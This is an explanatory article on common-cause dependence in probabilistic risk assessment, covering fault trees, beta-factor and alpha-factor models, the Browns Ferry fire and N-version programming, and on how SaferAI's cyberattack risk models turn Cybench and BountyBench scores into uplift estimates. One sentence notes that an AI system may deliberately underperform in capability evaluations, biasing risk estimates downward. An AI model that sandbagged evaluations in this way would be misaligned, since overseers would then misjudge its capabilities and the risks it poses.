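# Common-cause dependence in risk assessment and the use of shared benchmark scores in AI uplift models

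## Fault trees, Monte Carlo simulation and the independence assumption

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method of estimating how likely and how harmful accidents are. Analysts break an accident into smaller events, give each event a probability, and combine them, often by multiplying. Engineers built the method for missiles and nuclear power plants, and researchers now apply it to AI-assisted crime. In each field, a product of many factors can be badly wrong if the factors rise and fall together but the calculation treats them as independent.

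*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk. One of its models covers ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals use software to encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. Five factors in this model depend on an AI system's score on a single benchmark, BountyBench: how many criminal groups attack, how many attempts each group makes in a year, and how often an attempt succeeds at breaking in, at running malicious code and at gaining administrator rights. The model multiplies these factors together. This raises the question of whether a computer simulation that draws values for the factors thousands of times may draw each one separately, or must draw them together because they come from one score.

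BountyBench asks an AI system to detect, exploit or patch 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws. Cybench, the source of five further factors in the same model, consists of 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions. Uplift is the change in a factor, or in the total risk, when attackers use AI, compared with a baseline without it.

For that baseline, Murray and colleagues assume ten criminal groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds, and about $0.8 million of damage per success. The product, 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, is about $102 million a year. The 6.4% is itself the product of the success probabilities for each step in the attack. An error in any one factor changes the total by the same proportion. Errors in several factors compound if they are in the same direction and partly cancel otherwise.

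### Fault trees and event trees

Risk analysts usually define a risk as a scenario together with its likelihood and consequences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) applies this definition, taken from a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick, to AI. Fault trees and event trees are the standard tools for laying out the scenario so that analysts can quantify it.

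The fault tree dates from 1962, when Bell Laboratories used it to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a calculation early in the Apollo project gave an unacceptably low probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and returning them safely, and the agency then largely avoided quantitative risk analysis until the Challenger accident of 1986. Nuclear regulators adopted quantitative risk analysis earlier. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) names the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

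A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, the "top event", and traces it back to combinations of basic failures. Take an invented cooling system in which two pumps draw water through one valve, and either pump can supply enough water without the other:

```
No cooling water
└── OR
    ├── valve sticks shut
    └── AND
        ├── pump A fails
        └── pump B fails
```

The branching points are gates. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. An analyst can use the tree to find the minimal cut sets, which are sets of failures that cause the top event but would not if any one failure were removed. The minimal cut sets in this tree are the failure of the valve alone and the failure of both pumps. Failure of the valve and pump A would also stop the water, but that set is not minimal because the valve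 failure is enough by itself.

Suppose that each pump fails on one occasion in a hundred when the plant calls on it, and the valve on one in ten thousand. If the failures are independent, the AND gate gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for the pumps. For an OR gate with two independent inputs the formula is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B),

which gives almost exactly 0.0002 for the loss of cooling. The subtracted term avoids counting twice the cases in which both inputs occur. Here it is one in a hundred million, so engineers often drop it.

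Small cut sets tend to dominate the result. The Electric Power Research Institute's *CSA Tutorial* (2026) gives an example in which one failure, A, causes the top event by itself. The top event has a probability of 0.0101. If A never happens, that probability drops to about 0.0001, but if a different failure, C, is certain, it rises only to 0.0104. A second pump makes a plant safer because it turns a cut set of one failure into a cut set of two. A flood that disables both pumps turns it back into a cut set of one. Engineers therefore have special models for common-cause failures, in which one shared cause makes two or more components fail within a short time.

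An event tree runs in the opposite direction, from an initiating event forward to its possible outcomes. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once in ten years. The first fork is whether the diesel generators start. If they don't, the second is whether the crew restores power before the batteries run down. With failure probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1 at the two forks, the worst branch has a frequency of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year, or once in ten thousand years. The probability at each fork is conditional on everything that has happened earlier on the branch. Analysts often use a fault tree to calculate the probability at each fork.

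Models of cyberattack use the same logic, but their top event is the attacker's success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the companion to the cyberattack study, starts from the harmful event and breaks it down into steps. Necessary steps go under an AND gate. For example, the attacker must both get into the system and run malicious code there. Alternative routes, such as deceiving an employee or exploiting a flaw in a public website, go under an OR gate. The paper adds a third gate, CHOICE, for routes that exclude each other, where an OR gate would wrongly give the attacker a second chance. An attacker who tries to smuggle data out through network traffic, for instance, cannot then fall back on an insider with a USB stick, because the first attempt may have exposed the operation.

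### When multiplication is valid

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. The general rule for two events is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and it holds whether or not they are independent. The shorter rule, P(A and B) = P(A)P(B), holds only if P(B given A) equals P(B).

Suppose pump B in the cooling system fails one time in ten when pump A has failed, instead of one time in a hundred, perhaps because the same crew maintains both. The probability that both fail is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, ten times the figure under independence. The probability of losing cooling rises from 0.0002 to about 0.0011, even though each pump is as reliable as before. If the pumps always failed together, the probability that both fail would be 0.01, a hundred times the figure under independence.

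Under an OR gate, this kind of dependence has the opposite effect. If deception works against 30% of businesses and a software exploit works against 50%, an attacker who can try both gets into 65% of businesses when the two are independent. If deception works only on businesses that are also open to the exploit, the figure is 50%, because deception adds no new victims. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will therefore understate the risk at AND gates and overstate it at OR gates. The net error depends on which gates most affect the tree's result.

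Multiplying probabilities is still valid for dependent events if the factors are the right conditional probabilities. Murray and colleagues did this for the steps of an attack by asking experts how likely each step was to succeed given success at the previous one.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and how a simulation handles one of them

So far every probability has been a single known number, but in practice the analyst is unsure of these numbers. PRA separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in outcomes, such as whether a pump with a known failure rate will start tonight. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about a fixed quantity, such as whether a pump's failure rate is one in a hundred or one in thirty. More test data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

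The ransomware model involves both chance and incomplete knowledge. Chance determines whether a given attempt to run malicious code on a small business's computers works. The long-run success rate of such attempts is fixed but poorly known. Murray and colleagues put it at 50% without AI, with a plausible range from 20% to 90%, and warn that their source material is weak.

Monte Carlo simulation carries such ranges through to the final result. The analyst first turns each range into a probability distribution. Murray and colleagues use beta distributions for probabilities, since these stay between 0 and 1, and a related bounded distribution for quantities such as the number of attackers. The computer draws one value from every distribution, runs the model with those values, and stores the output. It repeats this many times (100,000 for one set of published estimates), and the analyst can then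 read a mean, a median or a 95th percentile from the distribution of stored outputs.

All the randomness in these simulations is epistemic, meaning that it represents uncertainty about the values of the inputs. Each run draws those values and then calculates the expected annual damage, without simulating whether particular attacks succeed. The output is therefore a range for expected annual damage and does not show how much damage would vary from year to year. Showing both would require two nested loops, an outer one for the unknown quantities and an inner one for chance. Murray and colleagues list this as a possible extension that they left out for simplicity.

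The way in which the computer draws the values affects the answer. Imagine two steps, and an analyst who knows only that each has a success probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, with even odds. If the computer draws the two separately, the product is 0.04 in a quarter of the runs, 0.16 in half of them and 0.64 in the remaining quarter, and its mean is 0.25. If the two values always match, the product is 0.04 in half the runs and 0.64 in the other half, and its mean is 0.34. Both the mean and the spread have grown, although the distribution for each step is the same as before. In general,

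E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where E stands for the mean and the covariance, Cov, is positive when X and Y tend to be high together. In the example it is 0.09, the whole of the difference.

Separate draws and perfectly matched draws are two extremes. The SaferAI simulations fall between them, because each run takes every factor from the same expert's estimates but draws the factors separately within those estimates. A fuller treatment would need a figure for the dependence between each pair of factors. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. The ransomware model has ten benchmark-dependent factors, so it would need 45 figures for those alone.

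### Three kinds of dependence

People can mean different things when they call the factors in a risk model "correlated", and they often switch between meanings when arguing about shared benchmark scores.

Events may be dependent because they share a cause. In a power plant, one flood can disable both cooling pumps. In a cyberattack, a skilled crew is more likely than a clumsy one to succeed at each step. Because the events themselves are dependent, multiplying the two pumps' overall failure rates can misstate the chance that both fail, even if each rate is known perfectly. One factor can also directly affect another. Murray and colleagues give the example of attackers who turn to a type of attack because it usually works, which would tie the number of attackers to the probability of success. Their model does not measure that link.

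Several factors in a risk model may depend on the same input. A plant engineer might calculate the failure probabilities of a pump and a generator from one forecast of the summer's highest temperature. In the ransomware model, the BountyBench score is used to calculate both the number of attackers and the probability of breaking in. If the analyst knows the score exactly, it is a constant and adds no variation. If the score is uncertain, for example because the assessment concerns next year's AI systems, the simulation has to draw it once per run and use that value in every factor that depends on it. Drawing it separately for each factor would produce runs in which the same AI system is very good at breaking in and very bad at the next step.

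Estimates may be wrong in the same direction even when the events are independent and the input is certain. Engineers who take the failure rates of two unrelated valves from the same incomplete maintenance records will set both rates too low. An expert who reads too much into a solved BountyBench task will set all five ransomware factors too high. In PRA, the link between estimates that rest on the same data or judgement is called state-of-knowledge correlation. The expert's mistake is a mapping error, which is made in translating a benchmark score into the value of a real-world factor. Measuring the score more precisely does not correct it.

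A shared error can also enter before any expert sees the benchmark score. Testers sometimes fail to draw out everything an AI system can do, either because they don't try hard enough or because the system deliberately underperforms. Murray and colleagues expect that explicitly modelling this possibility would reveal a "massive common cause of underestimation" across all their risk models, with more influence on the result than any other parameter.

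## How fault-tree analysis handles common-cause failures

In a common-cause failure, one shared cause disables several components, as when a single maintenance visit leaves two valves shut. The standard handbook is *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, which the consultancy Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick wrote with outside specialists in 1988 and 1989 for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Electric Power Research Institute. Engineers usually call it by its report number, NUREG/CR-4780.

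Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick distinguish the root cause of a common-cause failure, such as a flood, from the coupling mechanism that lets the cause affect several components at once. The components might share a power supply, a room, or a maintenance crew. The definition excludes cascades, in which one component's failure causes another's, because an analyst can usually draw that link directly in the fault tree.

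### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was checking for air leaks with a candle and set fire to the foam that sealed a cable opening. The fire spread along the cables, many of which controlled safety equipment. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called it the most serious accident to date at a commercial light-water reactor in the United States.

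Operators needed the reactor's eleven relief valves to keep the pressure low enough for low-pressure pumps to replace the water that was boiling away. Seven failed early in the fire, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. The only water then came from a small pump that normally drives the control rods and could not have kept up for long. Workers repaired the valves in time and brought the reactor to a safe shutdown.

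The root cause was human error, and the coupling mechanism was location. The safety systems were independent on paper, but the plant had not followed the cable-separation rules meant to stop a fire in one cable tray from disabling systems that back each other up.

The NRC's analysts added a calculation about the fire to the agency's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400. They treated the failure of the last four valves as a random event with an average waiting time of five and a half hours, and concluded that the valves had a 63% chance of failing sooner than they did. Lewis and colleagues objected that the failure was not random, because all four valves ran on compressed air from a single tank, which the operators had emptied by using the valves so often. They compared the calculation to giving a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank of petrol a 15% chance of going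 500 miles on the next one.

### Bounding dependence in the Reactor Safety Study

Elsewhere in the study, the analysts had to put numbers on dependent failures with almost no data. They started from two extremes. For the two pumps of the cooling system, each of which fails one time in a hundred, these are 0.0001 under independence and 0.01 at most, because two pumps cannot both fail more often than either one does. (Using independence as the minimum ignores the possibility that one failure makes the other less likely.) The analysts then took the geometric mean of the two bounds, which is the square root of their product:

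√(0.0001 × 0.01) = 0.001.

Samanta and Mitra (1981) explain in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* that the analysts assumed the true probability followed a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that the bounds lay symmetrically around its middle.

The method needs no data on joint failures, but it assumes weaker dependence between more reliable components. For two identical components that each fail with probability p, the bounds on the probability that both fail are p² and p, and their geometric mean is p^1.5. This implies that once one component has failed, the other fails with probability √p. That probability is one in ten for the pumps but one in a thousand for components that each fail one time in a million, even though a flood is just as likely to reach both components however reliable they otherwise are.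 Samanta and Mitra therefore warn that the method increasingly underestimates dependent failures as components become more reliable.

Lewis and colleagues, whom the NRC had asked to review the study, singled out its treatment of control rods, which shut a reactor down when they slide into the core. The analysts wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000, so if the rods fail independently, the probability is one in a trillion (10⁻¹²). For the upper bound, the analysts assumed that all three rods would fail in 1% of the cases in which one did, which gives one in a million (10⁻⁶). The geometric mean of these two figures is one in a billion (10⁻⁹).

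Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." They thought the lower bound was absurdly low, and the geometric mean gives it as much weight as the upper bound. An ordinary average of the two bounds would be about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher than the geometric mean.

During a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany, the whole emergency shutdown system did not work. The NRC's staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years of experience. With monthly tests, that implies a failure probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ each time a plant needs the system, four to five times the figure in the Reactor Safety Study. A single event is weak evidence for a rate, but it suggests that the study's figure was too low.

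Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study's overall estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bands were too narrow, and gave the inability to quantify common-cause failures as one reason. They still considered fault trees and event trees a sound method and wanted the NRC to use them more. Where data were as poor as they were for the control rods, they preferred to carry upper and lower bounds through the calculation rather than pick a single number between them.

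### Naming the cause, or estimating what is left over

An analyst who has identified a shared cause, such as an empty air tank at Browns Ferry, can add it to the fault tree as a separate basic event. Suppose that each of four relief valves independently fails one time in a hundred, and that the tank runs empty in one emergency out of 500. The probability of four independent failures is 0.01⁴, or one in a hundred million. An empty tank disables all four valves and has a probability of 0.002, so it accounts for nearly all the risk that all four fail.

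Lewis and colleagues thought plants should protect against common-cause failures mainly through this kind of attention to particular causes. They listed eight causes, including fires, earthquakes, floods, explosions and human error, and argued that if a plant has adequate defences against each, much of the debate about how to model common causes becomes irrelevant. But no such list is complete. Fire did not stand out as an important cause of accidents in the Reactor Safety Study, even though the Browns Ferry plant had a fire in the year the NRC published the study.

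The other treatment is to estimate how often components fail together for any reason the tree leaves out. Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick define common-cause failures as dependent failures whose causes the analyst has not included as basic events, so the category shrinks as the tree becomes more detailed. An analyst who adds fire to the tree should remove fires from the records used to estimate the remaining common-cause failures, or the calculation will count fires twice.

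Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026), in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, describe how software builds the remainder into the tree. (PSA, probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for PRA.) The program replaces each component's basic event with an OR gate. For the first of three pumps, the gate looks like this:

```
Pump A fails
└── OR
    ├── A fails on its own
    ├── A and B fail from a shared cause
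    ├── A and C fail from a shared cause
    └── A, B and C fail from a shared cause
```

The event "A and B fail from a shared cause" also appears under pump B, so both pumps fail whenever it occurs. The basic events in the enlarged tree are independent, so the ordinary rules for AND and OR gates apply again. Engineers use parametric models to assign probabilities to the new events.

### The beta-factor model

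The simplest of these models has one parameter. Fleming, an engineer at Gulf General Atomics, developed it for gas-cooled reactors in the 1970s. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause, and the model treats every shared cause as disabling the whole group of similar components. If Q is the total failure probability of one component, then

probability of failing alone = (1 − β)Q

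probability that the whole group fails from a shared cause = βQ.

Two pumps can both fail because of a shared cause or because each happens to fail alone, so

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]².

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability of joint failure is 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108, about eleven times the 0.0001 calculated by assuming independence.

Adding a third pump lowers the probability that all the pumps fail by only about 7%, to 0.001 + 0.009³, or just over 0.001. If the pumps were independent, a third would lower the probability by a factor of 100. Halving β, perhaps by moving one of the two pumps to another room, would cut the probability by nearly half and might cost less than a third pump.

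For two pumps, the geometric mean from the Reactor Safety Study is 0.001, close to the beta-factor result. For three pumps, the bounds are 0.000001 and 0.01, so the mean drops to 0.0001, a tenth of the beta-factor result. Two methods that give similar results for pairs can give very different results for larger groups, because the failure rate of pairs does not determine how often three components fail together.

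Fleming and Raabe estimated β for six types of component and found similar values, between 0.1 and 0.2. They suggested that β might be a more fundamental measure than the rate of common-cause failures. Samanta and Mitra report several objections. Apostolakis did not accept that the similar values justified this conclusion. Edwards and Watson questioned the ratio because nobody had shown that dependent and independent failures are alike enough for one to be a stable fraction of the other. A more practical objection was that, in a group of three components, a failure of two and a failure of all three added equally to the estimate of β.

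### Multiple Greek letters and alpha factors

Two later models separate failures of two components from failures of three or more. Both can use the same data. Suppose plants with three pumps of the same type have recorded 113 failure events. One pump failed in 108 of them, two failed together in 3, and all three failed together in 2. That makes 108 + 6 + 6 = 120 failures of individual pumps.

The multiple Greek letter model keeps β as the share of component failures in which the cause affects at least one other component. Here that is 12 of 120, or 0.1. It adds gamma (γ), the share of those shared failures in which the cause reaches at least two others, which is 6 of 12, or 0.5. A group of four needs a further letter, delta, and so on. For three components,

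Q1 = (1 − β)Q

Q2 = ½β(1 − γ)Q

Q3 = βγQ,

where Q1 is the probability that a particular pump fails alone, Q2 that a particular pair fails from a shared cause, and Q3 that all three do. The ½ is there because each pump belongs to two pairs. If Q is again 0.01, the values are 0.009, 0.00025 and 0.0005. The probability of losing all three pumps, including rare combinations such as a shared failure of two and a separate failure of the third, is about 0.00051. The beta-factor model gave twice as much because it treated every shared failure as a failure of all three.

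In the alpha-factor model, the analyst counts events instead of failed components. Alpha-k (αk) is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k components fail, so in this example α1 = 108/113, α2 = 3/113 and α3 = 2/113. Bäckström and colleagues give the general formula for a group of m components:

Qk = [k / C(m − 1, k − 1)] × (αk / αt) × Q,

where αt = α1 + 2α2 + … + mαm. The term C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of sets of k components to which a given component belongs. For three pumps failing together it equals 1, and the formula gives 3 × (2/120) × 0.01 = 0.0005, the same as before.

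The two models therefore express the same information in different ways. Alpha factors are more practical in one respect: plants record events, so the statistical uncertainty of the estimates is easier to calculate. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, describe the alpha-factor model as one of the most widely adopted.

The formula also depends on how a plant tests its equipment, which Degonish (2026) discusses in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*. If a crew tests two pumps on the same day, each test day gives two chances to observe a single failure and one to observe a joint failure. If the crew alternates between the pumps, and tests the second only when the first has failed, each test day gives one chance of each. The same recorded ratio of joint to single failures therefore corresponds to a joint failure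 probability of α2 × Q under alternating tests and almost double that under same-day tests.

### The steps of an analysis

Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick divide the work into four stages. In the first, the analyst studies the system, defines the problem and draws the fault tree with ordinary component failures. In the second, the analyst identifies groups of components that might fail together, using a qualitative review to find shared designs, locations and procedures, and then a rough calculation to screen out groups that could not affect the result much.

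Most of the work is in the third stage. The analyst adds common-cause events to the tree for the groups that remain, chooses a parametric model, and estimates its parameters from historical records. The records rarely match the plant being analysed. If two of four pumps failed somewhere else, the analyst has to estimate what the same cause would have done to a group of three. Many reports are also ambiguous. A pump that was leaking oil but still running might have failed if it had had to take over from another, and the analyst can count such a case as a fraction of a joint failure. In the last stage the analyst calculates the result, tests how sensitive it is to the assumptions, and documents the work.

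The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, adopted this framework in its own procedures in 1992. In 1998 the NRC published more detailed guidelines, NUREG/CR-5485, by Mosleh, Rasmuson and Marshall. The guidelines define a common-cause group as a set of components that have a high potential to fail from the same cause and are usually similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and surroundings. They also give separate formulas for different testing schemes, and a method for revising the probabilities when one member of a group has already failed.

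That last case comes up whenever an inspector finds a broken component. Suppose it is one of the two pumps with β = 0.1. Bäckström and colleagues describe three ways to treat the other pump. If the inspector knows that the cause was confined to the broken pump, the other pump's failure probability stays at 0.01. If the cause is unknown, it was shared with probability β, and the other pump's failure probability rises to about 0.11. The most cautious option is to assume that the other pump has failed too, with probability 1. A successful test of that pump can justify going back to 0.01.

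The choice has regulatory consequences because NRC guidance on inspection findings states that an increased potential for common-cause failure often accounts for a substantial part of a finding's risk significance.

### Where the numbers come from, and how far to trust them

For US plants, the common-cause failure (CCF) parameters come from a database that the NRC maintains with Idaho National Laboratory. Staff search plants' equipment failure reports for events with a shared cause. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) documents the estimates from data up to 2020. The laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* page presents them both as alpha factors, each with a probability distribution, and as multiple Greek letter parameters. The laboratory uses only the most recent 15 years of data so that the estimates reflect current equipment and practice.

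A recent window contains fewer events, and joint failures are rare, so a few of them can greatly change an estimate. In the invented record of 113 events, one more failure of all three pumps would have raised the estimate of Q3 from 0.0005 to 0.00073, or by nearly half. Analysts stabilise such estimates by starting from a prior distribution, often drawn from many types of component, and updating it with the specific records. With so few new events, the choice of prior can strongly affect the answer.

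Common-cause estimates can be too high or too low. NRC staff have warned that uncertainty in common-cause modelling can lead to overestimates that influence regulatory decisions. They want clearer guidance on which components to group together and on failures that affect more than one reactor at a site.

A plant that has fixed its maintenance procedures should not have the same β as one that has not, so it would help to know how often each kind of cause leads to joint failures. Researchers have proposed a causal alpha-factor model for this purpose, but Bäckström and colleagues report that the cause labels in the US database are not detailed enough to estimate its parameters. An international database shows that errors by operators and maintenance crews account for a large share of common-cause failures, but engineers use its cause labels only for qualitative work. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton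 (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, add that many events do not have one clear cause and that the resulting estimates are very uncertain.

All three standard models also depend on symmetry. The components in a group must have the same failure probability, and any pair must be as likely to fail together as any other pair. This is reasonable for identical pumps maintained in the same way, but less so if one pump is newer or runs more often. For such cases, Bäckström and colleagues recommend an older alternative, the basic parametric model. The analyst enters the probability of each common-cause event directly instead of deriving it from a total failure probability that all the components share. In one version, the analyst also leaves each component's own failure probability at its full value and adds the shared failures on top. This would slightly overestimate the total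 for each of the three pumps, at about 0.011 instead of 0.01, but it gives the analyst more freedom.

Human error can break the symmetry in another way. Samanta and Mitra studied technicians who test or calibrate several instruments one after another. A technician who gets the first instrument wrong is likely to repeat the mistake on the second and third. If the mistake begins with the third, the first two still work, since the technician has no reason to go back to them. The number of failures therefore depends on where the error starts, which a single β does not capture.

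An analyst cannot simply borrow a beta factor for the ransomware model, partly because of the symmetry assumption. The number of criminal groups and the chance that an attempt breaks in are different kinds of quantities, and neither is a component failure. No database like the NRC's records which factors moved together across thousands of comparable attacks. The analyst can still look for the shared cause and represent it separately in the model.

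### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The difficulty of a task can be a shared cause of failure, just as an event such as a fire can. Software engineers found this when they tried to protect computer systems with redundancy, as spare pumps protect a reactor. Running three copies of one program does not protect against programming errors, because all three contain the same ones. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and the system acts on the majority's output. With three versions, a mistake in one does no harm if the other two are right. The gain in reliability depends heavily on whether the versions fail independently.

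*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of that assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran every version on one million inputs. The programs were individually reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed together on a couple of them.

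Knight and Leveson rejected a statistical model that assumed independence, at the 99% confidence level, because it could not account for so many coincident failures. The embedded-systems engineer Jack Ganssle stresses in a summary of the experiment that many of the versions failed in exactly the same way on the same data. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. They had originally concluded only that independently written programs did not fail independently on this particular problem, which does not imply that voting was worthless.

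Eckhardt and Lee had offered an explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. On any one input, two teams that work separately fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that the system might meet, the probability that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

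The first term is the result if failures are independent. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. The teams' failures can therefore be correlated even if the teams don't communicate, share a textbook or copy each other's mistakes.

For example, suppose that no version fails on nine inputs in ten, and that each version independently fails 10% of the time on the rest. A single version then fails on 1% of all inputs, like the pumps. Two versions both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times the figure if failures were independent across all inputs. Three versions all fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1³ = 0.0001, so adding a third version cuts the risk of total failure to a tenth, whereas adding a third pump hardly changed it under the beta-factor model. If the output is a simple yes or no, a majority vote among three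 versions is wrong with probability of about 0.0028, which is between three and four times better than a single version. If failures were independent across all inputs, the vote would be more than thirty times better.

The same mathematics applies to cyberattacks on businesses that are not equally well defended. Suppose an attack has two steps, and both are easier against weakly defended businesses. Even if the steps are independent for each business, an attacker who succeeds at the first has probably targeted a weakly defended business, and is therefore more likely than average to succeed at the second. Multiplying the two average success rates would understate the attacker's chances. Murray and colleagues avoid this by using conditional probabilities, provided that the experts accounted for the dependence in their answers.

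Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later examined why the faults in the 27 programs coincided. In some cases, different programmers had made equivalent mistakes in a difficult part of the problem. In others, the mistakes looked unrelated and were in quite different algorithms, but still caused failures on the same inputs. The researchers concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to reduce such faults. The question has become practical again because language models have made it much less expensive to write a program several times. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with generating many versions from one specification.

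## How Cybench and BountyBench scores become risk estimates

The ransomware model is one of nine that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025. Each estimates the annual economic damage from one type of attack, first without AI and then, using benchmark scores, with AI of a given ability. To turn a score into a damage figure, the researchers had to decide which benchmark to use for which factor, how to convert the score into a level of ability, and how much that ability would help a criminal. Some of these decisions affect several factors.

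### Nine attack scenarios

A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method. The researchers classify attackers on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from amateurs (OC1, for "operational capacity") to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). Their example lists of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations. They removed implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favoured attacks that are already common or that AI seemed likely to make noticeably easier. Four cybersecurity experts helped them settle the final list.

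| | Attacker | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1: one amateur with up to $1,000 | Redirects a company's invoice payments after a phishing email |
| 2 | OC2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Buy stolen passwords, copy private data and extort the owner |
| 3 | OC2 | Steal passwords through phishing and sell them to other criminals |
| 4 | OC3: about ten professionals with up to $1 million | Overwhelm a bank's or retailer's systems with traffic, sometimes for ransom |
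| 5 | OC3 | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized company |
| 6 | OC3 | Ransomware against a large company |
| 7 | OC4: a leading state-level institution | Cuts power to tens of thousands of customers of a regional utility |
| 8 | OC4 | Cuts power to about a million customers of a major utility |
| 9 | OC5: the top cyber unit of a leading state | Steals weapons designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

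Scenarios 5 and 6 form a pair, as do 7 and 8. The pairs are meant to show whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended targets. The models don't cover entirely new kinds of attack, and they hold defences constant even though defenders can use AI too.

### Attackers, attempts, success and damage

All nine models multiply the same four kinds of factor as the ransomware model: attackers, attempts, success and damage. Because they count attackers and attempts separately, the models can distinguish AI that attracts new criminals from AI that lets existing ones work faster.

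Murray and colleagues take the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods. It lists 14 "tactics", or goals, such as Initial Access (getting into a network), Privilege Escalation (gaining administrator rights) and Lateral Movement (spreading from one machine to others). The researchers considered drawing a detailed tree of routes through one typical network instead, but decided against it because data at that level are scarce, a single network would not represent the rest, and experts would have had to estimate too many numbers.

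A tactic becomes a step in the model only if failing at it would end the attack. The attacker must succeed at every step, and the model does not allow for partial success. If an attacker has to spread through a network several times, one probability covers all the moves. The researchers also try not to count the same obstacle twice. For example, they sometimes leave out Defense Evasion because the probability of success at another step already accounts for the chance that antivirus software catches the attacker.

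The values without AI come from crime statistics, company surveys and a good deal of guesswork. The ransomware model, for example, uses an estimate of ten criminal groups. To reach it, the researchers started from about 700 "affiliates", crews that carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by a larger operator. They assumed that 200 of these are professional groups of about ten people, that 80 of the 200 attack companies of the right size, and that 32 of the 80 both steal and encrypt data. About 29% of the 32 would get in through a software flaw, which leaves nine or ten groups. Other plausible assumptions gave between one and 40.

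A cybersecurity expert reviewed each of these baseline models. To test whether a review would catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

### Why these two benchmarks

The most direct way to measure uplift would be to compare attackers who have AI with attackers who don't. Such studies are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one on state spies breaking into a defence contractor. Nor can such studies measure uplift from AI systems that do not exist yet. The researchers therefore use benchmark scores as risk indicators, meaning measurements from which they infer the values of the risk factors.

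The researchers screened 24 cybersecurity benchmarks for ones that other researchers took seriously, that resembled real attacks, and on which the best AI systems still scored well below the maximum. They also needed fixed scoring rules and tasks they could rank by difficulty. Most benchmarks failed because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI system to grade the answers. The researchers chose Cybench and BountyBench, although neither tests the ability to deceive people, which is central to the phishing scenarios.

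The Cybench tasks come from "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams break into deliberately flawed systems to find a hidden piece of text. They cover cryptography, web security, forensics, reverse engineering and exploitation. Cybench measures a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, which was nearly 25 hours for the hardest tasks, according to the website AI World. This measure is rough because a tedious task can take a long time without being hard.

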